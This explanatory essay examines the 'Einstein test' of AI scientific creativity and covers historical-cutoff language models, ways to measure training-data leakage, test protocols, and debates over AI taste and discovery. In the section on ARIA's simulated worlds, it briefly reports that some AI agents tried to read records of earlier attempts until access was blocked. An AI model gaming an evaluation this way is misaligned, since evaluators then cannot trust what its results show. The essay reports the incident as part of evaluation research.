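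It is too early to say how original the Riemann proof is. In March, Tao had expected a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The proof may contain one of these, but people have not yet worked through it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

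### Can AI ask good questions?

Buzzard told Roytburg in July that people had tried to get machines to ask mathematical questions but the results were "abysmal", because the questions were boring, obviously true or obviously false. Before the Riemann proof, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, similarly admitted that the company's Astra model was not posing interesting new conjectures or building new branches of mathematics.

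Computer scientists have been working on this since at least the late 1970s, when Douglas Lenat built the Automated Mathematician. The program started with simple concepts, combined and varied them, and kept those that seemed interesting. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. However, Djajadikerta explains in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that many of its discoveries were implicit in the way Lenat had written mathematics into the program.

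Djajadikerta thinks today's systems have a similar weakness. An AI that generates research ideas has to decide which are good, and the easiest way is to check whether they fit existing science or would pass peer review. A new idea may do badly on both. He also cites a study of 41 million papers in which research done with AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, apparently because AI draws scientists towards problems with plenty of data. That is stronger evidence about how people choose to use AI than about what AI could propose.

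A counterargument is that very few mathematicians pose great conjectures. Andrew Wiles became famous for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which was more than three centuries old, and people don't call him uncreative because he didn't pose it. Even Erdős, who posed thousands of problems, posed many that turned out to be easy. An AI system could produce thousands of questions in an afternoon, so only a small fraction might need to be good, provided that it or someone else could identify them.

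Solving a hard problem also involves posing smaller ones. While reasoning about unit distances, OpenAI's model wrote that "number fields deserve a closer look". It then had to work out which properties those number systems would need. Mathematicians do the same when they break a problem into parts. Gowers saw no permanent barrier here, and guessed that AI would soon become very good at building theories and asking interesting questions.

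These are good reasons to call the systems of 2026 creative, but they don't refute Hassabis. His definition of AGI requires the abilities of the greatest scientists, which include posing new questions. He said he would want to see several examples, such as a new conjecture that mathematicians agree is "super meaningful". That agreement could take a long time. Much of the importance of Riemann's hypothesis became clear only in the century and a half after he proposed it, as mathematicians worked out what would follow from it.

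### TasteVal and the training of taste

Hassabis thought machines would have to learn taste by doing experiments, as graduate students do. His host in Bengaluru, Govindan Rangarajan, suggested apprenticing a language model to one great scientist who would correct it constantly. Rangarajan argued that training on feedback from many people averages out their preferences and produces nothing very interesting.

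Jaffe and Sherburn tested one part of taste in *TasteVal* (2026). They gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. They compared the models with the best attempt at each problem by 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as these attempts, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

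This seriously challenges the idea that taste is the hardest thing for machines, at least where taste means knowing which experiment to run next. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the eight problems, and AI experiments give an answer quickly. Choosing a problem that will still seem worthwhile in ten years is a different skill. METR and Epoch AI got much less impressive results in tests that left more of the research design to the models.

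### A disputed discovery in biology

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. If the agents decided for themselves what was worth pursuing, the discovery would be better evidence of taste than a proof, because a DNA database doesn't come with a list of famous open questions.

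CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

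Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. If Anthropic is right, Claude's finding could be creative in the first sense even though the Copenhagen team made it earlier. If Mestre is right about the guidance, Anthropic's biologists supplied much of the taste. In early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do, so it was too soon to say whether the discovery was important.

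## The Einstein test: what it asks and what passing would show

In the Einstein test, a developer would train an AI system only on what people had written up to about 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. It can take decades to find out whether a new scientific idea is important, and the test avoids that wait by using an idea already known to be important.

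Passing the test under strict conditions would be strong evidence of the creativity that Hassabis finds missing in today's AI, but it would not show that the system had every other human ability. Failing would show little, because almost any human physicist would fail too.

### Versions of the test

Hassabis had suggested a similar idea in an interview with *Time* in 2025. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, proposed another version that year in *The Einstein AI model*. Wolf had been an excellent student, but during his doctorate he found that he could hardly invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thinks the usual AI exams reward the talent that made him a good student, which was answering other people's questions. He suggests picking a breakthrough too recent to be in a model's training data and seeing whether the model starts asking the right questions.

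Wolf's version needs no specially trained model, so testers could use the best one available. However, he counts only one or two breakthroughs of the right size a year, and scientists may not recognise them until much later. Testing on an old discovery avoids both problems, but testers have to train a new model without any text written after the discovery.

Hassabis has also used special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space, time and motion, as the target. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) gives his cutoff as 1901, four years before Einstein published the theory. Mentat's *The Einstein test* gives 1905 and links this version to Google's developer conference in May. These later versions may explain why an October article used the 1901 date for his February proposal.

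### What physicists knew in 1911

In Newton's theory, which general relativity replaced, two bodies attract each other with the force

F = G × M × m ÷ r²

where M and m are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The formula was extremely accurate. Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in July 2026 why Einstein wanted to replace it anyway.

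One problem was that the force depends on where the two bodies are at this moment, so if somebody moved the Sun, the pull on the Earth would change at once. Light from the Sun takes eight minutes to get here, and according to special relativity nothing can travel faster. Physicists already had a similar formula for the force between electric charges, and Maxwell's equations make it compatible with special relativity by adding magnetism. But the same mathematics would make masses repel each other, as like charges do.

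Einstein's main clue was a coincidence. Newton's theory also states that force equals mass times acceleration, so for a falling object

m × a = G × M × m ÷ r², and therefore a = G × M ÷ r²

The object's mass cancels, which is why a feather and a brick fall at the same rate in a vacuum. But the m on the left measures how hard the object is to accelerate, and the m on the right measures how strongly gravity pulls it. Newton's theory doesn't explain why the two should be equal. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, another researcher at Google DeepMind, recounts that experiments had confirmed the equality to about one part in a billion.

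In 1907 Einstein thought of an explanation for why gravitational and inertial mass are equal. When a car goes round a bend, its passengers feel a push towards the outside. Forces like this, which people feel when their surroundings accelerate, are always proportional to an object's inertial mass, which is how hard it is to accelerate. If gravity is the same kind of force, the two masses have to be equal. Someone in a windowless lift could not tell whether it was standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space, and someone falling freely would feel no gravity. The idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region is called the equivalence principle.

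The principle implies that a falling apple is moving in a straight line and that a person sitting still in a chair is not. That can be true only if space and time are curved. Brown compares this to the map on an aeroplane's screen, where the shortest route from San Francisco to London looks bent because the map shows the curved Earth as flat.

Newton's theory had one known failure. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and the pull of the other planets explained all but about 43 arcseconds of this shift per century. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the remainder would take more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. That was a reasonable guess, because they had found Neptune in 1846 by explaining an oddity in the orbit of Uranus the same way.

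### The failed theory of 1913 and the equations of 1915

In 1912 Einstein realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces and asked his mathematician friend Marcel Grossmann for help. They soon found the right tool, the Riemann tensor, which describes how a space curves at each point. Grossmann derived from it a quantity very close to the one in the final theory. They rejected it because they wrongly concluded that it disagreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging. The theory they published in 1913 had ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning.

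By the summer of 1915 Einstein knew that this theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and could not deal with rotation. In November, racing against the mathematician David Hilbert, he sent the Prussian Academy a new paper every week for four weeks. On the 18th he announced that his new equations explained Mercury's orbit, and on the 25th he presented their final form:

Rᵢₖ − ½ × gᵢₖ × R = −κ × Tᵢₖ

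The left side describes the curvature of space and time. The quantity gᵢₖ determines distances and durations, and Rᵢₖ and R summarise how these vary from place to place. On the right, Tᵢₖ describes matter and energy, and κ is a constant. The labels i and k each stand for time or one of the three directions in space, which gives ten separate equations.

Einstein would have failed a two-year test starting in 1911, because his 1913 theory was not yet general relativity.

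### How the cutoff changes the difficulty

Einstein included the equivalence principle in a 1907 review article, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could learn it from its training data. In another paper, published in 1911, he used the principle to predict that the Sun bends passing starlight by half the amount that general relativity gives. That paper would be in the training data if the cutoff were in December 1911, but not if it were in January.

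| Cutoff | Target | Already in the training data | Left to discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | Special relativity | Maxwell's equations; failed attempts to detect the ether | The principles and the equations |
| Early 1905 | Special relativity | Also Lorentz's equations of 1904 | What the equations mean |
| 1906 | General relativity | Special relativity | The equivalence principle, curvature and the final equations |
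| End of 1911 | General relativity | Also the equivalence principle and half the bending of light | Curvature and the final equations |
| End of 1913 | General relativity | Also curvature and the failed equations | The final equations |

The special relativity version is harder to mark. Hendrik Lorentz thought that light travelled through an invisible substance, the ether, and that objects moving through it became shorter. He and Einstein used the same formula to convert the time t at position x into the time t′ for someone moving at speed v:

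t′ = (t − v × x ÷ c²) ÷ √(1 − v² ÷ c²)

Here c is the speed of light. Henri Poincaré called t′ a fictitious time, whereas Einstein took it to be the time a moving clock really shows. Djajadikerta notes that Lorentz's and Einstein's theories at first explained the known experiments about equally well. An examiner who checked only the formulas would therefore pass a machine whose theory still relied on the ether. The equations of general relativity were themselves new, so they give an examiner something more definite to look for.

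### A protocol with a secret choice of discovery

Five researchers from Canada, Israel, Denmark and the United States published a five-stage procedure for an Einstein test in May 2026. The procedure would work for any great discovery.

1. The developer tells the testing team how the system works and how the developer will train it.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough that the developer does not know in advance. The committee collects everything people knew before it and removes anything later. The system can train on this material and consult it during the test, and the testers check that it has had no other source of knowledge.
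3. The testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time, without pointing to facts that look important only in hindsight.
4. A team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. It supplies the results of any experiment that was possible in that period. If the system asks for one that was not, it can design an alternative, which the team has to carry out.
5. The system works until it gives an answer or gives up. The experts check the answer against the historical discovery. To pass, it must be formally equivalent or better.

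Keeping the choice of breakthrough secret prevents developers from tailoring a system to relativity. It also makes the test expensive, because each new breakthrough needs its own dataset and probably its own training run. The researchers left the time limit, the computing budget and the number of breakthroughs for others to decide.

Neutral guidance is hard to write. For special relativity, the five researchers suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But time dilation was a consequence of Einstein's theory, and physicists first measured it decades later, so the question would give the system a large part of the answer.

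The fourth stage could also make general relativity easier to find than it was for Einstein. A system that had read his 1911 prediction might ask the expert team how much the Sun bends starlight. The team would presumably supply the first successful measurement, made by Arthur Eddington in 1919. It was about twice the 1911 figure, so the system would learn both that the theory was wrong and by how much. Einstein had to find the missing factor of two by reasoning, without a measurement. Astronomers of the time could have made one during an eclipse, but Brown recounts that clouds ruined one expedition and that the First World War broke out just before another could take its pictures.

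### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Three weeks before Hassabis described the test in Bengaluru, Zahavy argued that a language model could not pass it. He relied on a distinction that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce drew between three kinds of inference. A wet street can illustrate all of them:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Rain makes streets wet, and it rained last night, so the street must be wet.
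- Induction draws a rule from many cases. The street was wet after each of a hundred rainy nights, so rain makes streets wet.
- Abduction invents an explanation for a surprising fact. The street is wet this morning, so perhaps it rained.

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. The street could also be wet because somebody washed it.

Zahavy accepts that language models are very good at induction and quickly getting better at deduction, but he argues that neither would have produced general relativity. Induction needs data that the old theory fails to fit, and there was hardly any. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, so an error of 43 arcseconds over that time is less than one part in 12 million of the distance it travels. A program that adjusted its theory to reduce this error would have added a planet like Vulcan rather than curved space, because curved space makes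 the theory much more complicated before it simplifies anything.

An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues supports this part of the argument. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on an article in *Nature*. The model produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system instead of finding one law for all of them. But it had learned only from orbits, whereas a language model can also read what physicists wrote about why some laws are better than others.

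Deduction cannot supply the theory either, because it only works out what follows from a set of assumptions. Zahavy thinks that a language model given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive the equations, and might even catch the mistake that delayed Einstein for two years. Zahavy does not think it could come up with the assumptions itself. Einstein got the equivalence principle by imagining how it feels to fall, and Zahavy argues that a model trained on text has no such experience. He proposes a world model in which an AI system could act, for instance by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens.

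Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, emphasizes another part of the argument, the role of conviction. Einstein could not accept that gravity and electromagnetism followed completely different rules, and this conviction guided his search when the data did not. Leslie adds that Michael Faraday looked for unity in nature partly because he believed God had made it orderly.

### Was there really nothing to go on?

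The best reply to Zahavy is that a contradiction between two good theories is also a signal. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly, which special relativity forbids. Brown says many physicists besides Einstein saw that Newton's law would have to be replaced. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) propose building AI systems that learn from such contradictions. A system would adopt provisional axioms, work out their consequences with algebra software, and revise the axioms whenever it met a contradiction, much as ordinary training revises a model's weights after a wrong prediction.

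Zahavy partly anticipated this. He concedes that an AI system could spot such an inconsistency, as it might spot a bug in a program, but says that finding an error is different from fixing it. He is right, since a contradiction does not show which of the two theories to change or how. But it does give the system a reason to look for a fix and a way to reject bad ones.

The data were also more informative than Zahavy suggests. Mercury's 43 arcseconds were tiny compared with its orbit but far too large to be a measurement error. Newton's theory didn't explain why the two masses were equal, even though experiments had confirmed the match to one part in a billion. This equality caused no wrong predictions, so a program would have to look for suspicious coincidences, not just minimise errors, to notice it.

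Zahavy's argument also applies less well to Hassabis's version of the test than it first appears. The jump he considers impossible is the equivalence principle, which Einstein had published before the 1911 cutoff. The system would still need another remarkable idea, that gravity is curvature, but by then Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into a single geometry, and mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. A test of Zahavy's claim should use a cutoff of 1906.

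虎嗅网 makes a similar case about special relativity, arguing that an AI system judges ideas by the old knowledge in its training data and so could never question absolute time, the assumption that time passes at the same rate for everyone. But the training data of a model with a 1901 cutoff could include doubts about absolute time. Ernst Mach called it a useless idea in 1883, and Poincaré wrote in 1898 that people have no direct sense of whether two distant events happen at once.

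It is even less clear that imagining a fall is the only way to reach the theory. Zahavy's evidence is a single case, Einstein's. Hilbert, who relied much more on mathematics than on physical intuition, reached nearly the same equations at almost the same time, although he had heard Einstein lecture on the problem. Some of Zahavy's other evidence was soon out of date. He cites language models' trouble with basic arithmetic as a reason to doubt that they could invent new physics, but about four months later a language model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

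Shalyt and colleagues think that new ideas are easy to come up with and that the real obstacle is judging which ones deserve years of work. Scientists seldom write down how they make that judgement, so models have little to learn from. Developers also train models to give answers that most people would accept, whereas Einstein spent years on an idea that most of his colleagues thought unnecessary.

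### Could luck or hints explain a pass?

Brown thinks that a large number of AI systems might find general relativity by trying all the options. One could concentrate on the equivalence principle, another could give up the idea that distant events happen at the same time, and so on. If the route to the theory involved 20 yes-or-no choices, there would be

2²⁰ ≈ 1 million

combinations, and a laboratory with enough computing power could try them all.

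A system that generated many candidate theories would still have made a legitimate discovery if it then picked out the right one by itself. It could reject candidates that were inconsistent, failed to approximate Newton's theory where gravity is weak, or gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. But if it submitted a million theories and the examiners recognised Einstein's, the examiners would have done the hardest part. The test should therefore allow only one final answer, or very few.

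Hints are a bigger problem, because the question itself is a hint. In 1911 few physicists thought gravity urgently needed a new theory, so asking the system for one reveals where to look and that there is something to find. A fairer prompt would list dozens of open problems from the period, including some that led nowhere, and let the system choose. The people who design the system also know the answer, and may unintentionally favour methods that suit it. The most obvious risk is contamination, in which later text slips into the training data.

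Testers can avoid contamination by inventing the laws themselves. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes five simulated worlds, each with about five rules that don't hold on Earth. An AI system has up to 24 hours to discover the rules by experiment. In early runs, some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts, so ARIA blocked access to them. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, but neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three in physics, ecology or genetics.

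These scores are a little generous, because ARIA counted the best of three runs and deducted nothing for wrong rules. The worlds are also much simpler than the real one. Their designers put the rules there for somebody to find, while in 1911 nobody could be sure that a better theory of gravity was within reach. Invented worlds are useful for testing whether a system can discover something it has never read about, but they can't replace a historical test of a major change in theory.

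### Would a pass show AGI?

Passing the Einstein test would not show that a system is an AGI by Hassabis's own standard, because he also expects an AGI to be consistent. A system could discover general relativity and still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. He may have meant the test as a final hurdle for a system that had already shown the other abilities, in which case it makes much more sense.

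A pass would show a lot about creativity. Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and they put general relativity in the last group. In July 2026 they could not name any AI discovery of that kind. Since Hassabis lists creativity separately among the missing abilities, a fair pass would be a good reason to remove it from the list.

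A pass would be a less reliable guide to science as a whole. Brown calls general relativity an extreme case, in which one person reached a true theory from very few observations. In most of science, researchers need many more experiments to find out which idea is right. Mullainathan wants to judge AI theories by how simple they are, how much they explain and how accurately they predict. Testers could apply those standards to problems from chemistry or biology too, and passes in several sciences would be much more convincing than one.

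A system that could repeat old discoveries might still not make new ones. Shalyt and colleagues suggest this might be because the remaining laws of physics are too complicated to find or too difficult to test, rather than because of a shortcoming in AI.

### Does an AGI have to pass?

Almost no human could pass the Einstein test. A machine could meet a definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, without passing it. Hassabis's definition requires the abilities of the best scientists in history, so he can fairly demand something as difficult as general relativity.

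But he can't fairly treat a single failure as decisive. Nobody knows whether Einstein himself would succeed if he had to start again in 1911 with different colleagues and different luck. A historical model might also fail because it had too little training text to learn to reason well, since much less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use. Einstein had read far less than such a model would be trained on, but current training methods need much more material than a person does.

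A more reasonable test would require at least one of many systems to succeed. Thousands of physicists were at work in 1911, and only one found the theory. The systems would need different training, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Each would also need years of working time, including enough to publish a wrong theory and recover from it.

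## Attempts to run the Einstein test

No AI system had passed the Einstein test by December 2026, and none had come close. In the most direct attempt, the model was so small that it did badly even on science questions for schoolchildren. Other teams have trained larger historical-cutoff models but have mostly checked their capabilities and whether later knowledge has leaked into them. A third group has tried to avoid training a new model by disguising historical discoveries or inventing worlds with unfamiliar laws.

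*Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using historical models to study people, warns that telling a modern chatbot to forget everything after a certain date doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially if its connection to the question is indirect. A chatbot told to forget everything after 1911 could still draw on what it has read about curved space, so this method is much easier than training a model on earlier text but less reliable.

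### Machina Mirabilis

In a project called Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained a model with 3.29 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He wanted to see whether the model would arrive at quantum theory, special relativity and general relativity.

The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists four stages of training. The model learned first from general pre-1900 text, then from physics texts, and then from examples of how to respond to physics questions. Finally, Hla used reinforcement learning on "contradictions", experimental results that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. The model had to work out why the old physics failed and was rewarded for its physics reasoning.

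This version scored 0.58 on a set of such problems. The card doesn't give the scale or explain how answers were graded, so the score is little help in judging how close they came to the real theories. Hla also chose the point in training where the score peaked, which slightly inflates it. A later version did better.

The model's best-known answer concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Nineteenth-century physics suggested that brighter light should give each electron more energy, but the energy actually depends on the light's colour. Einstein's explanation in 1905 was that light comes in packets, each with an energy proportional to its frequency f. An electron absorbs one packet and uses some of the energy, W, to escape from the metal. It therefore leaves with at most

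E = h × f − W

where h is Planck's constant. According to 张, Hla's model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. That is close to half of Einstein's idea. The other half is the link between energy and frequency, which allowed physicists to test the theory by changing the colour of the light. The model took its idea no further, and it failed on most of the other problems. It usually imitated the way old books discuss physics without showing that it understood how the observations fitted together.

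The model failed even though its prompts described the observations that turned out to matter, which a physicist in 1900 had to pick out from many other puzzles. For general relativity, Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. Zahavy believes a language model could not come up with that thought experiment by itself, so even a complete success would not have refuted him.

The added training was another source of hints. Rewarding good reasoning about the photoelectric effect requires knowing which explanations are promising, and nobody knew that in 1900. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) also note in *A Language Model from 1913* that the model learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written freely. Those answers could pass on modern ideas and ways of reasoning without mentioning any modern facts.

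Hla has also released a model of the same size trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. According to its model card, *GPT-1905*, its training data covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. The model is therefore suitable for the special relativity version of the Einstein test, but the card reports no attempt.

### Talkie-1930 and TypewriterLM

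Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a much larger historical model in *Introducing talkie*. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They cite Hassabis's question about general relativity as an inspiration, but that test can't be run on Talkie because the theory was already famous by 1930. They suggest testing for later ideas instead, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and the patents for the helicopter and the photocopying process.

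So far they have tried the more modest task of teaching Talkie to program. They showed it a few example functions in Python and gave it 100 tries at each new problem. Every correct answer was either a simple one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, Talkie saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Talkie had presumably never read about a programming language, so it was applying the idea of an inverse to something new, but changing one character is far easier than inventing a theory of gravity.

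Luo and colleagues' model, TypewriterLM, has a more suitable cutoff of 1913. It has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English, of which almost 98% came from books in Harvard's library. A corpus of Royal Society papers supplied just 70 million tokens, or 0.13%. The language is also a problem for the Einstein test, because Einstein published his 1907 and 1911 papers on gravity in German. The equivalence principle would appear in the training text only if English writers had discussed it. Luo and colleagues mention the test as a possible use for historical models, but their experiments mainly measured general ability and contamination.

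Other teams are also training models on historical text. Economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-weight models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX*, an October 2026 paper, reports that Ranke-4B was trained on 80 billion tokens. It also introduces models trained from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. A multilingual model could combine such collections, and Levine and colleagues call adding other languages a high priority.

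### How later knowledge leaks in

Levine and colleagues measured how surprising Talkie found short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. A language model gives every piece of text a probability, and the measure is

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

Each halving of a description's probability adds one bit of surprise, and dividing by the length makes long and short descriptions comparable. For a model with no knowledge after 1930, surprise should be higher for later events. It was higher for Talkie, particularly for events in the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise rose around the cutoffs of historical models but stayed about the same throughout for Llama 3.1, a modern model.

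These averages show that most later text is missing, but they can hide individual leaks, so Luo and colleagues also tested the models with questions on 1,744 of the events. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each answer contained correct information that was not in the question. The table shows the results for the versions trained to answer questions.

| Model | Cutoff | Weights | Training text | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
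|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The last column looks reassuring, but a model can reveal a leak only if it remembers what it has read. TypewriterLM showed knowledge of only a fifth of the events before its cutoff, most of which its training text probably covered. If it remembered leaked events equally well, the share of later events in its training text would be about

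0.6% ÷ 20.3% ≈ 3%

This is a rough estimate. Leaked events probably appear less often in the text and so are harder to remember, which would make the true share higher, but some correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Even a low average leak rate isn't enough for the Einstein test, because one clear explanation of curved space could spoil it.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to catalogues, which sometimes date every volume of a series by the year the series began. This mistake is especially risky for a physics test because scientists publish in long-running journals. A 1920 volume of *Nature* explaining relativity would pass a 1913 filter if the catalogue dated it to 1869, when the journal started.

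Talkie's developers found that it had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. An earlier, smaller version could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president. The developers had used a program to look for phrases that didn't belong to the period, but it missed some documents. They list wrongly dated books, and modern introductions and footnotes in old books, as likely sources of the later information. 张 reports that Talkie sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

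Older software for turning scanned pages into text makes many spelling errors. Newer AI software makes fewer, but it sometimes adds modern facts to the text. Levine and colleagues are building their own software to avoid both problems.

Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues started with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to produce practice conversations. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the chat version therefore isn't a purely historical model. Willison (2026) also asked Talkie to draw a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a modern image format. Talkie replied that such a picture "was generated in 1860", which suggests that it hadn't learned what SVG was and made up an answer.

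TypewriterLM's developers were stricter. Every answer in its practice conversations could use only words from a particular historical passage and a short list of ordinary words such as "the", and a program rejected answers that broke this rule. Claude still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, although people checked them for modern knowledge.

### Why a small model's failure means little

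The main obstacle is the shortage of old text. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That is 60 times as much text as Talkie had, almost 300 times as much as TypewriterLM and about 700 times as much as Hla's model. TypewriterLM's developers partly made up for the shortage by training on their collection about two and a half times, for a total of 140 billion tokens.

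Because models with less text are usually also smaller, the gap in computing power is even wider. A common estimate for the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

This gives about 4 × 10²⁰ for Hla's first stage and about 2 × 10²² for Talkie. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which is two years old, has 405 billion weights. Its total is therefore about 4 × 10²⁵, nearly 2,000 times Talkie's and almost 90,000 times Hla's.

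The old text is also of lower quality. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The team also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse on general tests, though removing questions that a person in 1930 couldn't have answered roughly halved the difference. The two models were similar at understanding language and working with numbers.

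Historical models are therefore far behind the models that have proved new theorems. On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-choice science questions for schoolchildren, Hla's base model got 23.9% right, about the score expected from guessing. TypewriterLM got 27.9% and Talkie 35.6%, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 51.6%. Part of the difference comes from the questions' modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the style of the 1800s, Hla's model improved from 32.3% to 36.0%, while Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0% but was still well ahead.

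On the original version of that common-sense test, Talkie scored about the same as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. GPT-2 XL couldn't have disproved the unit distance conjecture, but a later language model did so within seven years. Hla's result is similarly weak evidence about what a large model with the same cutoff could do. Few people expected a very small model to reach Einstein's theories, and the result suggests that it can't, even with generous hints.

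Even the best historical model, Talkie, scored poorly on knowledge of its own period. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models can represent the past, Talkie's chat version scored 22.6 for period knowledge, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Talkie's base version was the best at judging which answers sounded authentic, but doing physics also requires factual knowledge.

A larger attempt may become possible. In April, Levine and colleagues said they hoped to release a GPT-3-level model that summer. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they thought would be enough for a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described the 13-billion-weight Talkie as one of the largest historical models. Moving the cutoff from 1930 back to 1911 would also remove nearly two decades of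 text. The original ChatGPT was also far too weak to do research.

### Disguising the discovery

Researchers could use today's best models if they hid which discovery they were testing. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper on how to check automated discoveries, includes a small experiment of this kind. An OpenAI model with 20 billion weights had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing description instead of adding to it. Three of the five pairs of explanations came from history. For example, distant supernovae look fainter than astronomers had expected, which could mean that the expansion of the universe is accelerating or that grey dust is blocking some of the light.

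The model received each pair in three forms. The first used the usual names. The second replaced the names with arbitrary symbols but kept the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. The third used symbols and left out the statistics. The model tried each pair 12 times in each form, and guessing would have been right half the time.

| Pair of explanations | Named | Disguised | Disguised, without statistics |
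|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating expansion or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model did well when it could recognise the episode, but its overall accuracy on the disguised versions was 48%, no better than chance. Relativity was the exception, because 1 ÷ √(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever letters stand for the quantities. Without the relativity pair, accuracy on the disguised versions falls to 35%. The Einstein test would therefore be hard to disguise, since a model can recognise the theory from its equations.

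The paper concludes that, on these five episodes, the model behaved as though it were recalling the answer rather than judging the explanations. The invented pairs make this less certain, because the model could not have read their history, yet its accuracy on them still rose from 25% to 83% when it saw the names. Ordinary physical terms may have helped it reason about what each explanation meant, so replacing them with arbitrary symbols may have made the task harder as well as hiding the source. A physicist might also struggle without those terms. Five pairs and one fairly small model can't settle the question, and choosing between two explanations is much easier than inventing one.

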